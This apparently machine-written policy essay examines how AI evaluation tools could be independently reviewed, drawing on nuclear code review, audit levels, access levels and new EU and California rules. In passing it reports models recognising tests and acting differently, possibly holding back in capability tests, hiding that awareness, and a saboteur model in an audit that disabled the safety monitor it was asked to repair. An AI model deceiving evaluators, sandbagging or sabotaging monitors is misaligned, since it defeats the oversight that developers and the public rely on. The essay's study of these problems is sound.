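Researchers have tried to measure how much a model's awareness of being tested distorts results, and to remove its effect. Kaplan compared the questions that looked most like tests with the others and found that the harmful training had shifted the answers to both about equally. That suggests awareness didn't drive those results, but Kaplan doesn't rule it out. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity during a test, and it behaved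 as it did with real users. The method is promising, but it requires access to the model's internals and may not work as well on a system that developed the habit without being deliberately trained to.

Validation on reference models can overstate how well a tool will work on a new system that recognises the test more often. Suppose a tool detects a hidden property 95 per cent of the time when a system doesn't recognise the test, and 20 per cent of the time when it does. If the reference models never recognise the test, validation will give a detection rate of about 95 per cent, but for a new system that recognises the test 60 per cent of the time, the true rate is 50 per cent. Adding more reference models that never recognise the test would make the 95 per cent figure more precise without revealing the drop.

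Evaluators could include reference models that recognise tests, which Treutlein and colleagues list as future work. Evaluators could also limit the tool's range of application to systems that are no better at recognising tests than the reference models. This would resemble the limits on NuScale's method. However, Li and colleagues measure awareness by asking the system, so a limit based on their method would, unlike a pressure limit, rely on honest answers, and a system that was hiding its behaviour could hide its awareness too.

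These doubts apply mainly to reassuring results. In one conversation from Anthropic's audit, a saboteur was asked to repair a safety monitor and disabled it instead. The auditor could recognise that as sabotage without knowing the tool's detection rate. If the audit had found nothing, the auditor would have needed to know that rate and whether it held for the model under test. Similarly, in capability tests, a system that completes a hacking task without cheating has shown that it is able to, whatever it believed about the test, but a system that fails may have been holding back.

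## Who could review AI evaluation tools, and with what authority

An outside organisation that examines AI safety tests may be doing one of three jobs. It may be evaluating a model, which means running tests on it and reporting the results. It may be auditing a developer, which means checking whether the company's safety practices match its promises. Or it may be reviewing an evaluation tool, which means checking whether the tasks, harness, grader and statistics produce reliable results. Idaho National Laboratory's work on SAPHIRE was a tool review, but most schemes for AI focus on models or developers.

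One kind of review can't replace another. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it had promised without noticing that a third of the reference answers were wrong. For the nuclear approach to work, reviews of the tools themselves need qualified reviewers, enough time and some authority.

### What current schemes examine

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) comes closest to describing a tool review. The Forum is an industry body whose member companies build frontier AI systems. It describes a methodology review, in which outside experts read a test's design and judge whether the test measures the ability that matters. A hacking exercise, for example, might test only puzzle-solving, and questions about pathogens might test general microbiology instead of the ability to help make a weapon. The experts also look for gaps in coverage and check the scoring and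 statistics. Because they don't run the test, they can miss programming mistakes. Replication testing, in which outsiders rerun the developer's tests, can find some of these mistakes.

Methodology review and replication would together cover much of what nuclear engineers call validation and verification. But in the Forum's account, the developer decides whether and when to invite reviewers and gives them only the minimum information necessary.

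*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on auditing developers. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. The costs and dates below are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026, and the later dates assume heavy investment.

| Level | Length | Typical access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
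| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the internals of key systems, test logs and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
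| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections as well | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, they rerun some of the company's own evaluations to confirm that the company ran them as described. An AAL-4 audit should detect deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

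The levels protect mainly against a careless or dishonest company, and much less against an honest company with a faulty test. If the reference answers are wrong, an auditor who reruns the test at AAL-2 will get the same wrong score. Even at AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues expect some unknown weaknesses shared by the whole industry to remain, and a fault in a test that every company uses would be one of them. They do want auditors to choose their own measures and to protect construct validity, so a good auditor might review the tools, but none of the four levels lists that review as a separate task.

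People who evaluate models also need access to them. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest three levels:

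- AL1 lets evaluators query the model and gives them minimal information about it. This might be enough for a minor update.
- AL2 adds limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and substantial information. It might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
- AL3 gives full access, including the ability to retrain the model. It might suit a very large jump in ability, or a release that depends on the result.

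They match these levels to the Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This is their own reading of the Code, and they expect the standards to change.

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is for outside evaluators who use tests others built. It tells them to write down what each test claims to measure, judge how accurate that claim is, and inspect individual questions where possible. In effect, the evaluators do a small review of the tool they are using. The guidance also describes preregistration, in which evaluators plan their experiments and have them approved before starting work on the model. It doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results, and it excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, which are among the hardest to validate.

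OpenAI asks evaluators to state what kind of claim a result supports. A test may show what a system can do at its best, how it compares with another system, or how well its safeguards resist attack. Each kind of claim needs a suitable harness, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A tool reviewer could treat the stated claim as the tool's intended use, since nuclear reviewers also need to know the intended use of a safety-analysis code before they can judge it.

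### Finding reviewers without a stake in the result

Premise 5 requires competent, independent reviewers who can get access. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that few organisations could do rigorous outside assessments, and that few experts combine deep subject knowledge with skill at drawing out a model's abilities.

Some of those experts will have conflicts of interest. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out that a company has a conflict of interest when it builds tests for its own products. An outside organisation also has one if it depends on repeat business from the companies it tests.

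The direction of the bias depends on how the company will use the result. A company that advertises its model's programming ability benefits from a test that is too easy. If the same company has to show that the model is below a danger threshold, it benefits from a test that rejects correct answers. A reviewer therefore needs to know what decision the test will support before looking for signs of bias.

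Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a bigger role for government bodies when the stakes are high and private organisations have other incentives. Government bodies can also use classified information, which some tests of weapons knowledge require. But public ownership doesn't make a tool's review independent, as the NRC's overlapping roles in SAPHIRE showed.

AI evaluation is also a small field, in which the same people often build tests, run them and help write the standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, all of which build or run evaluations. Their experience makes the proposal more practical, but a qualified reviewer of METR's tool might well be a competitor or a former colleague. The paper recommends that auditors disclose their finances and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and that at AAL-3 and above someone other than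 the audited company pay for the audit. These rules reduce the pressure to please a client, but they can't correct a mistaken idea that the whole field shares.

Shared software creates a similar problem. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own programming agent. This reduces the risk that evaluators using a bare harness will miss an ability that ordinary users could get from the model. But if every evaluator used only Codex, a fault in it would affect all their results, just as simulators derived from RELAP5 may share errors. OpenAI presents Codex as a minimum, so evaluators can also use their own harnesses.

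Access may be easier for tool reviewers than for people who evaluate models. With only the tool and some stored transcripts, a reviewer can check reference answers, read the scoring program or compare a grader with human experts. These checks don't require an unreleased model, and they could have found most of the faults that OpenAI, Epoch AI and METR reported in 2026.

Validation with planted properties is harder because somebody has to retrain copies of the model, which requires AL3 access. A company may worry that evaluators will leak its secrets or misuse a version of the model that lacks safeguards. Even the word probabilities available at AL2 can reveal a model's size. Charnock and colleagues think controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and other established precautions can probably deal with these risks.

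Time may be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is hardly enough time to retrain copies of a model, validate a tool on them and then test the original.

### Tests that publication would spoil

If reviewers publish the questions in an AI test, the next model may learn the answers in training, whereas publishing the test problems for a nuclear code doesn't change how a reactor behaves. The International Network therefore suggests keeping questions or answers private, and OpenAI prefers private or newly written tasks.

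Sharing a detailed method for testing a dangerous ability could also help someone reproduce that ability. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members agree evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. But what evaluators should share and withhold is still an open question.

Confidential review is a partial answer. Reviewers can read sensitive material on the owner's premises, or work in a secure computing environment that hides the test from the developer and the model's internals from the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried such an environment, built with OpenMined's software, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

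Reviewers could also examine a random sample of tasks, then publish those tasks and retire them from the test. If 30 per cent of a test's tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimated for SWE-bench Pro, a random sample of ten will include at least one broken task about 97 per cent of the time. If reviewers find no faults in 59 random tasks, they can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 5 per cent of all the tasks are faulty. This assumes that they can recognise faults, which is harder when the fault is an error in research-level mathematics than when it is a missing file.

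### Whether any authority can reject a method

Premise 6 is that some decision depends on whether the tool is accepted. AI companies make decisions that depend on test results, such as OpenAI's decisions about extra safeguards, but nobody outside a company has to accept its tests first.

The EU AI Act comes closest to giving an authority that power. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine companies that break the rules. According to the International Network, the Code of Practice also requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity (results that hold outside the test conditions) and reproducibility.

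The Commission could therefore conclude that a company had used an inadequate method, but it would be ruling on that company's compliance with the law after the company had chosen its test. The Act has no procedure for approving an evaluation tool in advance or setting limits on its use.

California has taken a different approach by regulating auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes as the first such framework in the United States. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with a state agency. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, despite the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

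According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the laws cover audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. The auditor must report whether the developer followed its own safety standards and describe the audit's limitations. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company during the past 12 months. The agency can remove auditors from the register for breaking the rules, but Mondaq describes no similar power over the tests they use.

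Under an earlier version of SB 813, a state commission would have developed standards for assessing AI systems and models, according to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and the other for systems that substantially exceed it. Under the final law, working groups help identify standards instead. Organisations that want the higher status must show that they can identify suitable metrics and methods, so the state will assess the organisations choosing a test more than the test itself.

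The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, arguing that California would be creating its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. Developers may also have a legal reason to volunteer for an audit, because SB 813 makes the audit relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm caused by a model. A claimant could presumably reply that the audit relied on a bad test, which would give courts some influence over testing methods, but only after the harm had occurred.

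California may soon go further. On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to speed up its work under both laws and to recommend by 16 November 2026 whether independent organisations should verify frontier companies' risk assessments. He also asked about placing verifiers inside the companies. Verification could extend to evaluation tools, because the risk assessments depend on them.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In late September 2026, leading AI executives met President Trump and endorsed an approach that Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes as favouring industry self-regulation over government oversight. The Associated Press reported that they signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could tell the board that a test was weak, but the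 accord gives nobody legal power to make the company replace the test.

| Scheme | Main subject | What it does about the tool | Power to reject a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Models and their developers | Sets general standards for evaluations | Indirect, through a ruling on the company |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors of developers | Judges whether some auditors can choose suitable methods | None |
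| White House accord | Developers | Leaves it to the company and its auditor | None |
| AI Assurance Levels | Developers | Has auditors rerun some tests from AAL-2 upwards | None |
| Charnock and colleagues' access levels | Models | Nothing directly | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Models and developers' tests | Describes reviews by invitation | None |
| International Network | Models | Has users check a test before relying on it | None |
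| OpenAI's playbook | Models | Asks evaluators to report their harness and checks | None |

Some authority could come from customers instead of a regulator. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems for sensitive work. A health ministry buying an AI system could likewise accept evaluation results only from tools that had passed an independent review. That would affect companies that want the contract, but it wouldn't stop them from releasing a model to everyone else.

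### Reviews that take longer than the tool lasts

Premise 7 is that a review can finish while the tool is still useful, so a review of an AI evaluation tool can't take as long as a nuclear review. The review of NuScale's loss-of-coolant method took 28 months from submission to approved report. METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra was released about three months later. The NuScale review took about nine times that long.

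The tools don't last long either. A two-year review of SWE-bench Verified that started when OpenAI published it would have finished about six months after OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after about five months.

A review of an AI test could be much shorter, because it doesn't involve thousands of pages of reactor physics. If five engineers each checked all 59 sampled tasks, at half a day per task, they would finish in about six weeks. Meanwhile, other reviewers could read the scoring program and test the grader.

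After one full review, reviewers could examine later changes according to their importance, as the NRC does. New tasks in the same format might need only a fresh sample, while a new grader would need another comparison with human experts. This works less well when the model under test changes, because the tool's owner doesn't control the model. Even if the tool stays the same, its validation may not cover a more capable model.

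The tool's owner can state its limits in advance, as METR does for very long time horizons. If a new model exceeded a limit, the evaluator would revalidate the tool or report that it no longer gives a reliable answer.

Another way to save time is to accredit the laboratory that runs the tests. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of accreditation with endorsements for specialist subjects, and Thurnherr and colleagues also recommend accreditation. An accredited laboratory could update a harness in days without waiting for approval. But OpenAI, Epoch AI and METR all used faulty tools for months despite having skilled staff. Accreditors therefore have to check a laboratory's results as well as its qualifications and procedures.

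An accrediting body could test laboratories by sending them the same unlabelled models, some with a planted property and some without. Like a blind calculation, this would show how often each laboratory was right and how much the results depended on who ran the test. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires laboratories to validate methods they develop themselves, and an accreditation scheme for AI could start from that rule.

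### A possible staged procedure

The parts of such a review already exist, but in different places. The table lists them in order, with the status of each as of October 2026.

| Step | What would happen | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The owner states what the tool measures, for which systems, and which decision it will support | OpenAI and the International Network recommend most of this |
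| Frozen version | The owner numbers the version and fixes the rules for adapting it to a new model | METR announces major changes, and researchers have tested adaptation rules |
| Verification | Independent reviewers read the code, sample the tasks and check the grader | Owners and users do parts of this, mostly without independent reviewers |
| Validation | Reviewers compare results with human performance or with models that have planted properties, and include clean models | Researchers do this in experiments |
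| Conditional acceptance | A body outside the developer records the permitted uses, the limits and what nobody reviewed | None of the schemes above does this for a tool |
| Use | Evaluators check that the new model is within the limits and, for important decisions, use a second tool | Outside evaluations happen, but few tools have formal limits |
| Correction | The owner reports errors, and developers check whether past decisions would change | Owners report errors voluntarily, but nobody requires developers to recheck decisions |
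| Reassessment | Acceptance expires after a fixed period or when an important assumption fails | Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audit findings |

Conditional acceptance turns reviewers' advice into a decision. Without it, a developer can keep using a tool after reviewers publish a list of its faults, much as the SAPHIRE review could end favourably with failures unresolved. The accepting body could be a regulator, a government buyer or a new organisation. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. They intend it to oversee people, but it could also keep a register of accepted tools.

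A new organisation would take time to set up, but the earlier steps can be taken before it exists. Owners can already invite outsiders to sample their tasks, and a developer can promise to recheck its threshold decisions whenever a tool turns out to be faulty.

### Cost, false assurance and outdated methods

A company that submits a code to the NRC usually pays for the review and hopes to profit from the approval. The owner of an AI test may be a non-profit that gives its results away. If it had to pay for a review, it might stop offering the test, and companies would then rely more on their own tests. Developers, insurers or governments could pay instead. The review should also be proportionate to how the test is used. A test that only helps a customer choose a programming assistant needs less scrutiny than one used to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

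An accepted tool could also make people trust a company more than they should. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one component but wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, the tool might correctly show that the main public model is safe while the company uses a riskier version internally or loosens a filter after the test. This risk is a good reason to audit developers as well as tools, but those audits would still depend on the tools for much of their evidence.

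Official acceptance could also keep a poor method in use. If a regulator had required SWE-bench Verified scores in 2024, companies might have had to keep reporting them after OpenAI showed that many of the tasks were faulty. Developers would also have had a reason to train their models for that test. The NRC's experience with fuel codes suggests that an approval is hard to withdraw once many people depend on it. An authority could reduce this risk by accepting several tools for the same purpose and giving each acceptance an expiry date.

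But a method can become entrenched without a regulator. Developers reported SWE-bench Verified scores for 18 months because their competitors did, and nobody had a duty to check the tasks again. If the benchmark's acceptance had expired after one year, someone would have had to re-examine the tasks about six months before OpenAI published its audit.
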